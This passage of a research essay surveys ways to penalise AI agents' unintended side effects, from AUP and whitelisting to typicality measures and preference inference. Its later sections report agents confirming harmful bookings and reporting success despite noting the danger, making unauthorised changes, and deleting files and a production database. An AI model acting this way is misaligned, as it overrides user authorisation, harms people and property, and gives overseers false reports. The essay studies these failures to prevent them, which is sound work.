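| Code of 1 number, 1 goal | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| Code of 4 numbers | 2.52 | 32.1 |
| Code of 16 numbers | 2.91 | 35.4 |
| Code of 64 numbers | 2.49 | 25.6 |
| 2 goals | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 goals | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 goals | 1.27 | 0.2 |

Longer codes did slightly worse, and the agent with eight goals caused little damage only because it achieved almost nothing. Turner and colleagues found that goals based on longer codes were harder to learn. One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS (2020) objected that the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a richer code from the effect of badly estimated abilities.

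### Are all goals affected together?

Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal was enough because an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are correlated. Turner had already given the same reason for AUP's random goals. Another NeurIPS reviewer found this explanation unclear and unconvincing, and pointed out that it mixes differences between goals with differences between actions.

The tests with several goals provide little evidence on this question. If those runs kept the code to a single number, as the description of the experiment implies, all eight goals were that number or a multiple of it. Penalties computed exactly would then have differed at most in strength. The fall in reward from 30.9 to 0.2 would have to come mainly from errors in the networks that estimated the agent's abilities, and would not show whether different goals are correlated.

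The random goal is better evidence. It protected green cells well in only one task, which counts against a strong version of the explanation. A weaker version is plausible because green patterns take up space on the screen and can block the agent's path, so destroying one affects many of the goals the agent might have. Destroying the family photograph would not affect many of those goals.

The penalty also has a limit that no choice of features can remove. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from one state to another in $k$ steps and back again in $k$ steps, its ability to pursue any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

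$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

With the discount factor of 0.97, this is 1 for a single step and 8.8 for ten steps, out of a possible 33. The penalty for moving a crate is therefore small, but so is the penalty for moving the wheelchair. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) instead adds a separate constraint on harm to the recipient of an agent's actions.

Later work still uses AUP, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the version in which a designer supplies the auxiliary goals. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the SafeLife experiment with a newer world model. Turner's summary of the SafeLife work still lists the success of a single goal as an open question.

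### Flickering screens

The living-room example implies that a world model will use much of its code to represent large changes that nobody cares about. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported such a case in *World Models* (2018). Their autoencoder reproduced detailed brick patterns that were irrelevant to play on the walls of one video game, but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for play in a racing game.

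Newer world models have the same problem. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a simple shape in front of random video clips. The agent's actions changed the shape, its size and its colour, while its position jumped at random at every step. DreamerV3, a widely used world model that learns by reconstructing images, encoded the position almost perfectly, although this was useless for prediction. When it then had to predict the next 15 steps without seeing them, it lost track of the shape. *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains a similar failure. A world model cannot distinguish a background video from things the agent's actions affect, so it uses part of its capacity to track the video.

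Zhang and colleagues address this problem without labels by training the model to infer the agent's action from two successive observations and to recognise which observations follow each other. Both tasks direct its attention to things the agent can control or that change predictably, and the model then reconstructs those regions separately from the rest. This model encoded the shape, size and colour almost perfectly and discarded most information about the random position. When the shape moved along a predictable path instead, the model kept the position too.

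For a penalty on side effects, controllability is a better guide than pixel area because it leaves out changes the agent didn't cause, such as a television flickering. But a robot also controls the dust it stirs up, which the penalty shouldn't count either. Training would get almost no signal from a vase the robot has never touched, because the vase looks the same in every observation and doesn't reveal the robot's actions.

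Other recent models go further and discard whatever is irrelevant to the task. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) filters each image before the model encodes it and penalises every region the filter lets through. Its agent performed much better than DreamerV3 when backgrounds were distracting. Islam and Huber also criticise models that divide a scene into objects, because these usually infer importance from appearance instead of the task.

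Research of this kind makes agents better at their tasks, but it may make their features worse for preventing side effects. If a robot's reward depends only on the box it has to move, training a filter on that task does not favor keeping information about the vase unless the vase gets in the way. The commenter who expected a useful agent to provide an impact measure automatically was right that the agent would ignore the air, but it might ignore the vase for the same reason. A model that reconstructs everything has at least some chance of recording that the vase broke.

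### The erased hard drive

Small changes are hard to detect even when people care about them enormously. A code that summarises a city of a million people would barely change if one of them died. A longer code or a more accurate decoder would help, but the weight given to the death would still depend on how much it changed the image.

Some losses don't change the image at all. If an agent passes powerful magnets over a hard drive, it may erase the only copies of a family's photographs, but the drive looks the same afterwards. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), TurnTrout concedes that his basic method, which permits only approved changes, wouldn't penalise the agent for this. He proposes extending the method to penalise an agent by how far it moves objects in a learned code, but says it isn't clear how to represent the loss sensibly even there.

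A predictive model is more likely to learn features people value than an autoencoder that only reconstructs the present image. For example, to predict whether a folder will appear empty when someone later opens it, a model must represent whether the drive was erased. But it will learn to do this only if its training data include such an event and it predicts far enough ahead. A family may not open the folder for months, and with the discount factor from the SafeLife experiment, a consequence 100 steps away counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one, and a consequence 1,000 steps away for less than one ten-trillionth as much.

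AUP would detect the loss of the files immediately if it had an auxiliary goal that depended on them. A goal learned from images of the room would not, so someone would have to supply a goal that does or let the agent observe the drive's contents.

### Do people and models share abstractions?

A more ambitious hope is that capable learners will come to represent the world in roughly the terms people use, whatever the details of their training. John Wentworth set out this view in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts:

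- For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away from the system.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- A wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

If $X$ is a system and $Y$ is something far away, there is a short summary $f(X)$ that predicts $Y$ as well as $X$ itself does, so $P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Random motion wipes out the influence of the gear's other details before that influence reaches the rest of the gearbox.

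This is a much better criterion than pixel area, which would ignore the contents of a hard drive, though they affect what people do for years, and give a lot of weight to a flickering screen that fills much of the image, though its effects on the rest of the world soon disappear. An early experiment on a randomly generated network of simple variables supported the first part of the hypothesis. About 3 to 10 numbers captured the relationship between two distant regions of 110 variables each. The experiment couldn't test the second part, because people have no concepts for regions of a random network.

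In the discussion of his proposal, Wentworth said he expects a mind's values to influence which concepts it uses, but not which concepts are available. He said an alien that didn't care about anything on the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree, because indifference has much the same effect as a lack of data. He also thought that an AI with a precise concept of a strawberry on a plate would produce the strawberry but still knock over vases on the way.

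Even if the hypothesis is true, it accounts only for which features a robot learns, not for how much each should matter. A robot might have its owner's exact concept of a vase and still give no weight to whether the vase breaks. Shared concepts would still help, since they would keep parcels of air out of the penalty and give people recognisable features to weight.

Commenters doubted that all human concepts are natural in this sense. One thought the hypothesis more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", which probably depends on human instincts and their evolutionary history. The same commenter observed that compression depends on what someone values only when it loses information. This is a serious problem for using learned features to prevent side effects, because every world model has to leave something out.

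*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives the hypothesis mixed support. It notes that both neural networks and higher areas of the brain develop representations that let them apply a concept in new situations. Concepts in networks often correspond roughly to directions in the learned representation, so a change in one concept can be measured separately from changes in others. But the separation is seldom perfect, and it can get worse during training before it gets better. A concept's direction also doesn't determine how much a change in that concept should matter.

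*Pixels over Symbols* (2026) compared models with 20 people on memory tasks. Models given features of natural images behaved more like people than models given abstract inputs did, although the latter were more accurate. Beyond a certain size, making one type of model larger improved its accuracy without making it more humanlike, and making another type larger made it less humanlike. These results suggest that a model's resemblance to people depends more on shared experience than on capability, which would be a weaker form of convergence than Wentworth hoped for. Zhang and colleagues' experiment also suggests that convergence is limited, since models trained on the same images kept different features depending on how they learned.

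The image features in *Pixels over Symbols* came from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, so some of the resemblance to people may come from human language. One commenter on Wentworth's proposal had suggested that a model trained to predict captions will learn the concepts people write in. Captions written for ordinary purposes are not labels in the sense used here, but they contain information about salience that pixels lack. People mention the vase on the table and hardly ever the air around it. But they write mostly about what is in view and worth remarking on, so captions rarely mention things like the insulin at the back of a fridge.

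## Can typical arrangements and typical changes serve as a standard?

People rarely mention the insulin at the back of the fridge, but it is there every day, and a robot could treat that regularity as a reason to leave it alone. More generally, a robot could learn how probable each state of a house is, and treat a change from a probable state to an improbable one as costly. The probability of a state or a change under a model of ordinary life is its typicality. The simplest formula for the cost is

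$$C = \ln p(\text{before}) - \ln p(\text{after}).$$

Suppose a mug is on the shelf 70% of the time, in the sink 29% of the time and broken 1% of the time. The penalty for moving it from the shelf to the sink is $\ln(0.70/0.29) = 0.88$, and the penalty for breaking it is $\ln(0.70/0.01) = 4.25$. Breaking the mug correctly gets the larger penalty, even though nobody told the robot that broken mugs are bad. The formula also discourages moving the wheelchair, which penalties based on reversibility did not. If the wheelchair is by the bed on 99% of nights and in the hall on 1%, the penalty for moving it to the hall is 4.6.

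But if birthday decorations hang in the living room on one day in a thousand, the penalty for putting them up is $\ln(0.999/0.001) = 6.9$, more than for breaking the mug. The formula measures only rarity, and people want some rare things. A model that takes the date into account does better. In a household that decorates on eight birthdays out of ten, the penalty on a birthday is $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.4$, so the formula favours the decorations. The formula would still penalise a party for a new job, which has no regular date.

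### What the probabilities depend on

The probability of a state depends on how long it lasts as well as how often it occurs. Suppose a mug breaks once a year. If somebody sweeps up the pieces within ten minutes, the mug is broken for about 0.002% of the year, and the penalty for breaking it is about 10.5. If the household leaves it broken on the shelf for three months, the penalty is only about 1. Typicality may therefore partly reflect what people care about, because they tend to clear away whatever bothers them. But a family too busy to repair things will appear not to mind damage.

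A designer can avoid this problem by measuring how typical each change is instead. Suppose a mug leaves the shelf 301 times a year, 300 times for the sink and once because it breaks. If the penalty for each change is the negative natural logarithm of its share, the penalty is 0.003 for moving the mug to the sink and 5.7 for breaking it, however long the pieces lie there.

Both versions depend on how finely the model describes the world. If it distinguishes 29 positions in the sink, each with a probability of 1%, then putting the mug in any one of them gets a penalty of 4.25, the same as breaking it. Relative reachability has the same weakness.

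The worst difficulty is with events that never occur in the record. Their estimated probability is zero, so their penalty is infinite. A common remedy is to add one imaginary observation of each possible state. After 1,000 days on which the curtains never burned and the front door was never green, burning the curtains and painting the door green both get a penalty of $\ln 1{,}001 = 6.9$. Counting can't distinguish between them, and many of the side effects people most want to prevent have never happened in their house. To rank such events, a model has to generalise from something other than that household's history.

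### Whitelisting

In 2018, TurnTrout proposed a much cruder standard, in which a change is either typical or not. His method, whitelisting, gives an agent recordings of acceptable changes and penalizes it only for kinds of changes that don't occur in them.

The agent divides what it sees into objects and assigns probabilities to what each object might be. For example, it might be 90% sure that an object is a vase and 10% sure that it is a heap of shards. If it knocks the object over and is then 5% sure of the vase and 95% sure of the shards, 0.85 of the probability has moved from "vase" to "shards". Unless the whitelist contains that change, the agent is penalized in proportion to the 0.85. Each permission applies in only one direction, so permission to turn shards into a vase doesn't allow the agent to turn a vase into shards. Permissions also combine, so if the agent may turn a log into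 planks and planks into a shelf, it may turn a log into a shelf.

TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of up to 25 squares. The agents' reward was for reaching a goal quickly and included no penalty for breaking objects. Their simulated vision had an average confidence of 80% in each object's true class, with varying amounts of noise. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With moderate noise, the agent with a whitelist finished every world without side effects. With more noise, it failed in up to 10 of the 100 worlds.

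The experiments in these worlds tested whether an agent can obey a whitelist despite poor vision, but they provide little evidence about whether a whitelist would contain the right changes in a real house. TurnTrout argues that gaps in the list cause missed opportunities but not unsafe behaviour, which is true only where doing nothing is safe. If the list omits breaking windows, for example, a robot can't break one to let smoke out of a burning kitchen.

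The method also shares some weaknesses with other penalties. TurnTrout says that a whitelisting agent will interfere with other people to stop them from causing forbidden changes, and may seal objects away to keep them from changing. An agent that comes to see a floor as a collection of tiles might no longer count tearing it up as a change. One reader thought the approach would help with house-cleaning robots but probably not with far more intelligent systems.

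### Is choosing the recordings a form of labelling?

A person who picks recordings because every change in them is acceptable is giving the agent a label. With one decision, the person can approve hundreds of changes, including some they never thought about. The method relies heavily on this approval.

Suppose nobody checks the recordings. If each hour of ordinary life has a 1% chance of including a glass breaking, 100 hours have a 63% chance of including at least one breakage, and 500 hours have a 99% chance. Once a breakage is recorded, the whitelist lets the agent break glasses without penalty. More data therefore makes an unchecked whitelist worse, because a single accident is enough to permit a change, just as a thousand deliberate acts would be. A penalty based on how often changes occur would still penalize breakage heavily. TurnTrout mentions another version, which penalizes a change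 only when it happens more often than it would have without the agent.

The choice of classes matters too. If the recordings show people throwing away junk mail, and the agent's class is "paper", it may also throw away a birth certificate. TurnTrout's proposed remedy is to replace the classes with a learned code, in which similar objects have similar codes. If an object's code changes from $z_1$ to $z_2$, the penalty is the distance to the nearest recorded change:

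$$\min_{(z_{\text{start}},\,z_{\text{end}})\,\in\,\text{whitelist}} \Big[d(z_1, z_{\text{start}}) + d(z_2, z_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

Suppose the code is a single number and the recordings contain one change, from 0 to 5. A change from 1 to 5 gets a penalty of 1, because the end matches and the start is off by 1. But a change from 0 to 0.1 gets a penalty of 4.9, although the change from 0 to 5 gets none. A designer can correct this by also whitelisting "no change" at every point. The penalty then can't exceed the distance the code moved, so the change from 0 to 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.1. How well the corrected penalty works depends on whether a birth certificate and a pizza leaflet are far apart in the code, which is the question of salience again. TurnTrout's grid-world test used classes, so it isn't evidence for or against this version.

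### Agents that prefer predictable states

Other researchers have trained agents to seek typical states rather than merely avoid leaving them. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, start from the observation that living things work hard to keep their surroundings predictable. People build houses, for example, partly to escape the weather. Their method is surprise minimisation. The agent keeps a model $p_\theta$ of the states it has seen so far in the current run, and its reward for reaching a new state is

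$$r(s_t) = \ln p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

Surprise minimisation penalises the agent for every moment that the wheelchair is in an unlikely place, which is a useful difference from the cost formula. The formula penalises only the change, so if the agent moves the wheelchair into the hall and later brings it back, the return cancels the penalty, apart from any discount for delay.

The method works well in environments that become disordered without intervention. In Tetris, where new blocks keep arriving, the agent learned to clear rows and played almost perfectly without being rewarded for it, because a nearly empty board is the easiest state to maintain. Agents that sought novelty made ever more varied piles of blocks and lost. In two versions of the shooting game Doom, surprise-minimising agents learned to avoid fireballs. Simulated humanoid robots fell less often at the edge of a cliff, on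 a treadmill and on a pedestal while objects flew at them.

None of these tests measured damage to things that the reward had left out. The method has a serious flaw for preventing such damage, because the agent learns what is typical from its own recent history. If a robot breaks a vase after 10 steps of a 100-step run, the vase is broken in 90% of the states the robot has recorded by the end, so a broken vase has become typical. The robot also has a reason to lock away the children's toys, because toys that nobody can reach stay where they are.

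A designer can correct the first problem by filling the agent's record with suitable states before it starts. Berseth and colleagues did this in Tetris with two boards, a solid box of blocks and a checkerboard, and the agent tried to reproduce each pattern. Those boards were labels because a person chose them. A designer could avoid labels by using photographs of the house taken before the robot arrived, which would make the penalty for breaking the vase last much longer. Berseth and colleagues suggest that discouraging unusual behaviour might reduce the harm from a badly specified reward, but leave this to later work. They also note that what an agent finds surprising depends strongly on which observations its designers include.

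### Learning order from arranged rooms

Robots that tidy rooms also need a standard for what is typical, and they usually get it from a collection of arranged rooms. For *LEGO-Net*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2023) used about 8,000 bedrooms and living rooms from 3D-FRONT, a collection of virtual rooms furnished by professional designers. They shifted and turned the furniture at random, then trained a network to predict the original arrangement from the disturbed one. To tidy a new room, the program moves each piece slightly towards the predicted arrangement, predicts again and repeats.

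This procedure has a close connection with typicality. If $\tilde x$ is an arrangement $x$ with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added, a network can learn to output

$$\Phi(\tilde x) \approx \frac{x - \tilde x}{\sigma^2},$$

and for small amounts of noise its best answer is the direction in which $\ln p$ rises fastest. The network therefore learns how to make a room more typical without calculating how typical it is.

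Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *TarGF*, turned the same idea into a reward. They trained on 756 rooms from 3D-FRONT and rewarded an agent for each movement by

$$r_t = \Phi(s_t)\cdot(s_t - s_{t-1}) \approx \ln p(s_t) - \ln p(s_{t-1}).$$

For small movements this is the typicality cost with its sign reversed. Suppose an object's usual distances from its normal place follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The cost of moving it a distance $x$ from the centre is then $x^2/2\sigma^2$. For a dining chair that people leave anywhere within about half a metre, the cost of a 10 cm move is 0.02. For a wheelchair that its owner always parks to within about 5 cm, it is 2. The costs differ only because people place the wheelchair more precisely, and that precision seems a reasonable guide to how much they would mind finding an object moved.

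In *TIDEE* (2022), Sarch, Fang and colleagues describe an agent that explores a simulated house it has never seen, finds objects that are out of place and puts them somewhere more suitable. They made rooms untidy by dropping objects in random places or pushing them in random directions. One part of the system learned to recognise displaced objects, and another learned where each object belongs.

The four systems drew on people's judgements to different degrees.

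| System | Source of typical states | Human judgements in training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL | The agent's own recent states | None in the main tests | Near-perfect Tetris |
| LEGO-Net | About 8,000 designed rooms | The designers' arrangements, and a class for each object | Restored symmetrical groups of tables and chairs in 91% of trials |
| TarGF | 756 designed rooms | The designers' arrangements, and a class for each object | Results about half as far from example rooms as those of an agent that first picked a target layout |
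| TIDEE | Default placements in 20 simulated houses | An "in place" or "out of place" tag for each object | Raters preferred its placements to the most common ones 54% of the time |

The designed rooms are a borderline case of learning without human labels. Nobody marked each chair as right or wrong, but the rooms were never lived in. Designers arranged them to show what a good room looks like, so they are closer to demonstrations than to records of ordinary life. TIDEE clearly used labels, because the program that automatically generated its tags treated the simulator designers' placement of each object as correct.

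TIDEE's results also suggest that simple counting can choose placements almost as well as TIDEE does. The strongest baseline put each object where objects of that kind had most often been in the training houses, and five human raters preferred TIDEE's placements only slightly more often than the baseline's. The raters preferred TIDEE's placements to the untidy ones 92% of the time, but to the designers' original placements only 34% of the time, where 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

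People may not share the designers' tastes, but TIDEE treats the typical arrangement as a default that written instructions can override. The simulated houses often had alarm clocks on desks, so TIDEE at first gave three such clocks about a 10% probability of being out of place. After extra training on one sentence describing a clock on a desk as out of place, the probabilities rose to between 62% and 76%.

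Tidiness leaves out too much to be a standard for preventing side effects. LEGO-Net and TarGF learned from rooms in which only positions and orientations had changed, so neither had any example of damage. A cracked vase in the right place would count as tidy. When Wei and colleagues disturbed a room heavily, LEGO-Net also produced a different tidy room from the original. That may satisfy a designer, but a blind resident who knew where everything was would find it much worse than a small mess.

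Knowing which end states are typical also doesn't prevent damage on the way to them. Wu and colleagues found that objects often collided when they simply followed the learned direction, because finished rooms contain no information about collisions. They had to add a hand-chosen penalty of 1 for each collision, which is the part of TarGF that most resembles a penalty for side effects.

### Weights in ordinary text

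Text and captioned images describe rare events that are missing from a record of one household. People write at length about house fires, lost pets and dead hard drives, and about what these losses meant to them. A model that learns to predict such writing is likely to learn that families grieve over a lost photograph and soon forget a broken kettle, even though a count of lost uses ranked the kettle higher. People produced most of this writing in the course of ordinary life rather than as labels.

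The probability of a sentence is a poor measure of typicality. "The mug broke" is more common in writing than "the mug stayed on the shelf", because people write about what is unusual. It would make more sense to ask a model directly which of two losses the owner would mind more. If it chooses loss $A$ over loss $B$ with probability $P$, a standard model of comparisons gives

$$w_A - w_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

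A model that chose the photograph over the kettle 95% of the time would give the photograph a weight 2.9 higher than the kettle's. These answers come from the model rather than from people, though later training on human ratings may have shaped them. They would also measure how reliably the model ranks two losses, not how much worse one is than the other. A torn photograph and a burned house might both be ranked worse than the kettle 99% of the time. The answers would also describe people in general, so they wouldn't help with one widow's bath water.

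### Knowing that an effect is bad and avoiding it

Recent benchmarks for computer-using agents show whether an agent that can identify a harm will avoid causing it, though they don't measure weights of this kind. The most informative, *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), has 600 office tasks in which no instruction or screen looks harmful by itself. In one, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the session's hot tub at 40 °C, and another notes that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each task has a harmless version that differs in a single fact, such as a tub at 32 °C. A program checks the server's records to see whether the agent confirmed the harmful booking.

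Ten configurations of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models confirmed the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of runs and completed 92–100% of the matching harmless tasks. When the user's instruction mentioned the danger in one sentence, they confirmed the harmful action in 1–22% of runs.

Zhou and colleagues also gave some of the models the relevant pages from each task and asked them whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning on, the models answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and only 9–15% of the harmless ones. But when the same models carried out the tasks as agents, they caused 18–51% of the harms, and they had answered "stop" for 81–89% of those. One DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict before going ahead in more than 80% of its harmful runs. In one case it wrote that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the booking and reported success.

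Without reasoning, the models were much worse at judging the pages. They answered "stop" for 62–73% of the harmful tasks but also for 38–44% of the harmless ones. The failure therefore has at least two parts: the models often fail to connect the facts when they don't reason, and they often continue with the task even after connecting them through reasoning.

How often the agent caused harm depended heavily on where the warning appeared. In one configuration without reasoning, the agent caused the harm in 58% of runs when the warning was in a colleague's email on the screen, and in 14% when the user quoted the same sentence. Prompting the agent to check the screen for dangers reduced the share of harmful runs by about 22 percentage points, with or without reasoning, but the share was still far higher than when the user stated the danger.

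Another test gives some evidence that the models treat certain effects as worse than others. Zhou and colleagues replaced limits on physical safety with budget limits of the same form, such as a cap of £250 on a tour. With reasoning on, DeepSeek broke 93% of the budget limits that appeared only on the screen, but 53% of the corresponding safety limits. If it had treated all constraints alike, the two figures would have been close. The difference is in the right direction, though it falls far short of a set of weights for different effects.

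Claude and GPT models did much better, causing the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, partly because several of them did less. Claude Opus 5.5 at its low setting caused none of the harms but also stopped in 21% of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort completed only 24% of the harmless tasks, mostly because it ran out of steps. At low effort it completed 84% and caused 3.6% of the harms, probably the best combination in the study.

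### Other measurements of unintended damage

The office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* instead test whether an agent keeps to what the user authorised. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of them and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. On ambiguous requests, the eleven models together made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs, although their instructions told them to ask. In a smaller study of three models, confirming actions reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% but lowered success by 13–17 percentage points. The benchmark gives every unauthorised change the same weight, so a stray internal comment counts as much as a confidential email to a customer.

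*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) comes closer to using weights. It notes that a scoring sheet written before a task can't list everything that might go wrong, such as an extra item in a shopping basket, so the paper's verifier checks the finished run again for unrequested effects and deducts more points for serious ones. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) also uses only benign instructions. In one example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet went along with a task whose harm became clear only during the work.

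For household agents, the difficulty seems to come earlier. *IS-Bench* (2025), which tests agents built on vision-language models in simulated household tasks, finds that the main bottleneck is perceiving and noticing risks. In Zhou and colleagues' tests in office software, by contrast, the general-purpose models opened the decisive page in at least 99% of the runs that required it. This difference is plausible, because an office agent can read on a web page that Mei is pregnant, while a household agent has to notice for itself that a pan handle sticks out over the edge of the stove. A house also leaves less room for error. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) notes that a slight misperception or a small deviation in a robot's path can injure somebody or destroy property.

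Evidence from outside the laboratory is mostly anecdotal. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collects users' reports about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One user lost nearly every file on a Mac during a clean-up task, and another lost a production database when the agent decided to run destructive tests. In every reported case, the agent had full access to the computer and no sandbox. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often such losses occur.

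### Pretraining and later training

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written for other purposes. In later training, developers adjust its behaviour with examples, ratings and automatic scores, many of which are human labels. If an agent became careful through pretraining alone, that would be a striking success for learning without labels, but any care it gained in later training would have come at least partly from labels.

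The benchmarks can't settle this, because the agents they test have been through both pretraining and later training. Zhou and colleagues compared different models and different amounts of reasoning, but not the same model before and after its later training. The clearest experiment would ask a pretrained model and its finished version to rank the same losses, then give both the same tasks. One complication is that a model trained only to predict text is bad at following instructions, so it might do little damage just because it does little.

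Developers' reports suggest that pretraining is not enough to make agents avoid damage. OpenAI gave its coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex specific safety training to avoid destroying data, according to the model's system card. Programmers' forums contain many accounts of deleted databases, so a model pretrained on them probably did not need this training to learn that such losses are bad.

Successive versions of Anthropic's models have become less destructive. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than with Opus 4.7. *Claude Code*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a more controlled comparison. Researchers took transcripts in which an agent had done something destructive and had two models choose what to do from the point just before it. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action roughly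 15–25% of the time, compared with roughly 40–48% for the older Opus 4.6. These figures are far above the rates in ordinary use because the researchers selected transcripts that contained damage. They also don't separate the effects of better pretraining and later training, since both may have changed between versions.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 bears most directly on the gap between recognizing a bad action and avoiding it. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its researchers found signs in the model's internal activity that it represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This evidence from internal activity agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found in written reasoning.

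These results could mean that pretraining supplies much of the knowledge of what people mind, and that later training determines how strongly this knowledge affects what the agent does. If so, labels would only need to train the agent to act on what it has already learned, rather than specify how bad each change is, as in a conventional penalty. The evidence fits this reading but doesn't establish it, because human ratings may also have taught the models which harms to mention when asked.

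A separate model, rather than the acting agent, could use its pretrained knowledge to judge each proposed change and supply the penalty, as long as it receives the right facts. When Zhou and colleagues paused a DeepSeek agent just before its final click and asked whether to carry out the action, harmful bookings fell by only 5 points without reasoning and 12 with it. If the crucial fact had been in an email several screens earlier, the agent answered "stop" in at most 14% of harmful tasks. But when they gave the same model all the pages together, with reasoning on, it distinguished the harmful tasks from their harmless counterparts almost every time. A check on Mei's booking would therefore need her client record as well as the page with the button.

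## When do these methods protect what people want changed?

An intact vase is an easy case because its owner wants it to stay as it is. But people also want dinner cooked, walls knocked down and spare rooms emptied, and they make changes themselves that a robot should leave alone. Most of the methods so far base their weights on how things are or how they usually go, so the weights can be wrong when nobody chose the present state or when someone now wants it changed.

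### States that are poor evidence of wishes

Suppose a living room is messy because its owner works two jobs. On each free evening she either tidies up or doesn't. A tidy room is worth $\theta$ to her, and tidying costs her $c$ in lost sleep. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she tidies with probability

$$P(\text{tidy}) = \frac{e^{\theta-c}}{1+e^{\theta-c}}.$$

If she tidies on one evening in twenty, $\theta - c$ is $\ln(1/19) = -2.9$. A robot whose model leaves out her need for sleep sets $c$ to zero and concludes that she dislikes a tidy room, with $\theta = -2.9$. If the sleep is worth 5 to her, the true $\theta$ is +2.1. The inference fails because it assumes the model includes everything that competes for her time. Any omission makes the robot underestimate $\theta$ by the value of what was left out.

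RLSP assumes that one person with one set of weights produced the observed state, which is false in a shared room. Suppose one flatmate wants the window open at night, the other wants it shut just as strongly, and they take turns. The robot infers that a single resident opens the window half the time and gives it a weight of zero. It will then open or shut the window whenever that is convenient, although both flatmates would object if it broke their agreement. The robot can also infer a preference that neither flatmate has. If they keep the heating at 19 °C because one wants 17 and the other 21, it infers a preference for 19.

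Researchers sometimes remove such disagreements from their data. In Housekeep, a collection of tidying tasks, crowdworkers marked the acceptable places for each object and often disagreed. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) adapts these tasks by combining the answers into one consistent user, who keeps each object in the kind of place that workers accepted most often. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but the combined preferences may not match those of anyone in a real household.

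Even one person's arrangement can have several explanations. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025) distinguish four: an object fits well in a place, it is easy to reach there, it belongs with the things around it, or people would expect to find it there. If the pans are in the top cupboard only because no other cupboard is deep enough, a robot that gives their position a high weight will leave them there even after the owner buys a better cupboard.

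People may also still be learning what they like, but most methods assume that their habits have settled. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested this assumption with simulated people in a five-by-five grid containing a hole and two prizes. Each prize was worth a whole number from 0 to 4, so there were 25 possible sets of preferences, and the observer began by giving each a probability of 4%. It then watched 181 runs by a simulated person who was still learning. An observer that assumed settled habits finally gave the true preferences a probability barely above 4%, and its inferences were worst for the earliest runs. An observer that allowed for learning did better in most cases, even when it was wrong about how the person learned.

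Preferences can be easier to infer while a person is still learning what they like. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. If the person's tastes are settled, their choice of button doesn't show which fruit they prefer, but a learner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. A single observed state lacks this evidence because it doesn't show what the person tried first. The weights are therefore too close to zero for tastes that are still forming and too high for failed experiments, such as nine kinds of tea that someone tried and left at the back of a cupboard.

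RLSP assumes that human effort produced the states people want, so it can miss good states that nobody arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people need but which the atmosphere contains in spite of what they do. Air is equally breathable whether or not people care about it, so observing it doesn't change the odds that they care, and RLSP gives it far too little weight. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable systems. A milder version could still occur at home if a robot built a shed that blocked the daylight from a kitchen window.

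The last case is a world that the robot itself has altered. In the hallway example, an intact vase made the robot 96% sure that the owner was careful. If the robot then breaks the vase and relearns its weights from the hallway after a software update, it will be 81% sure that she is indifferent, and it will be less careful with the next vase. The new weights are biased towards accepting whatever damage the robot has already done. A log of the robot's actions would correct this, but only if it also covered any other robots that had worked in the house.

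### Jobs that require disorder or loss

Cooking destroys ingredients and demolition destroys a building, but the instructions usually identify what has to go, so a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty. A controlled burn, which destroys undergrowth so that a later wildfire has less fuel, is harder because its benefit may come years later. Turner and colleagues had their planning agents compare outcomes up to nine steps ahead. An agent that looked only a little way ahead would count the damage from the burn without counting the wildfire it prevented.

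Clearing a hoarder's house and working in a children's playroom are harder still, because what people want to lose or disturb is mixed up with what they want to keep. Suppose a woman has filled her house with 5,000 newspapers over twenty years and asks a robot to clear them out so she can reach her cooker. The robot should throw away the newspapers but keep the twelve letters from her late sister that are somewhere in the piles.

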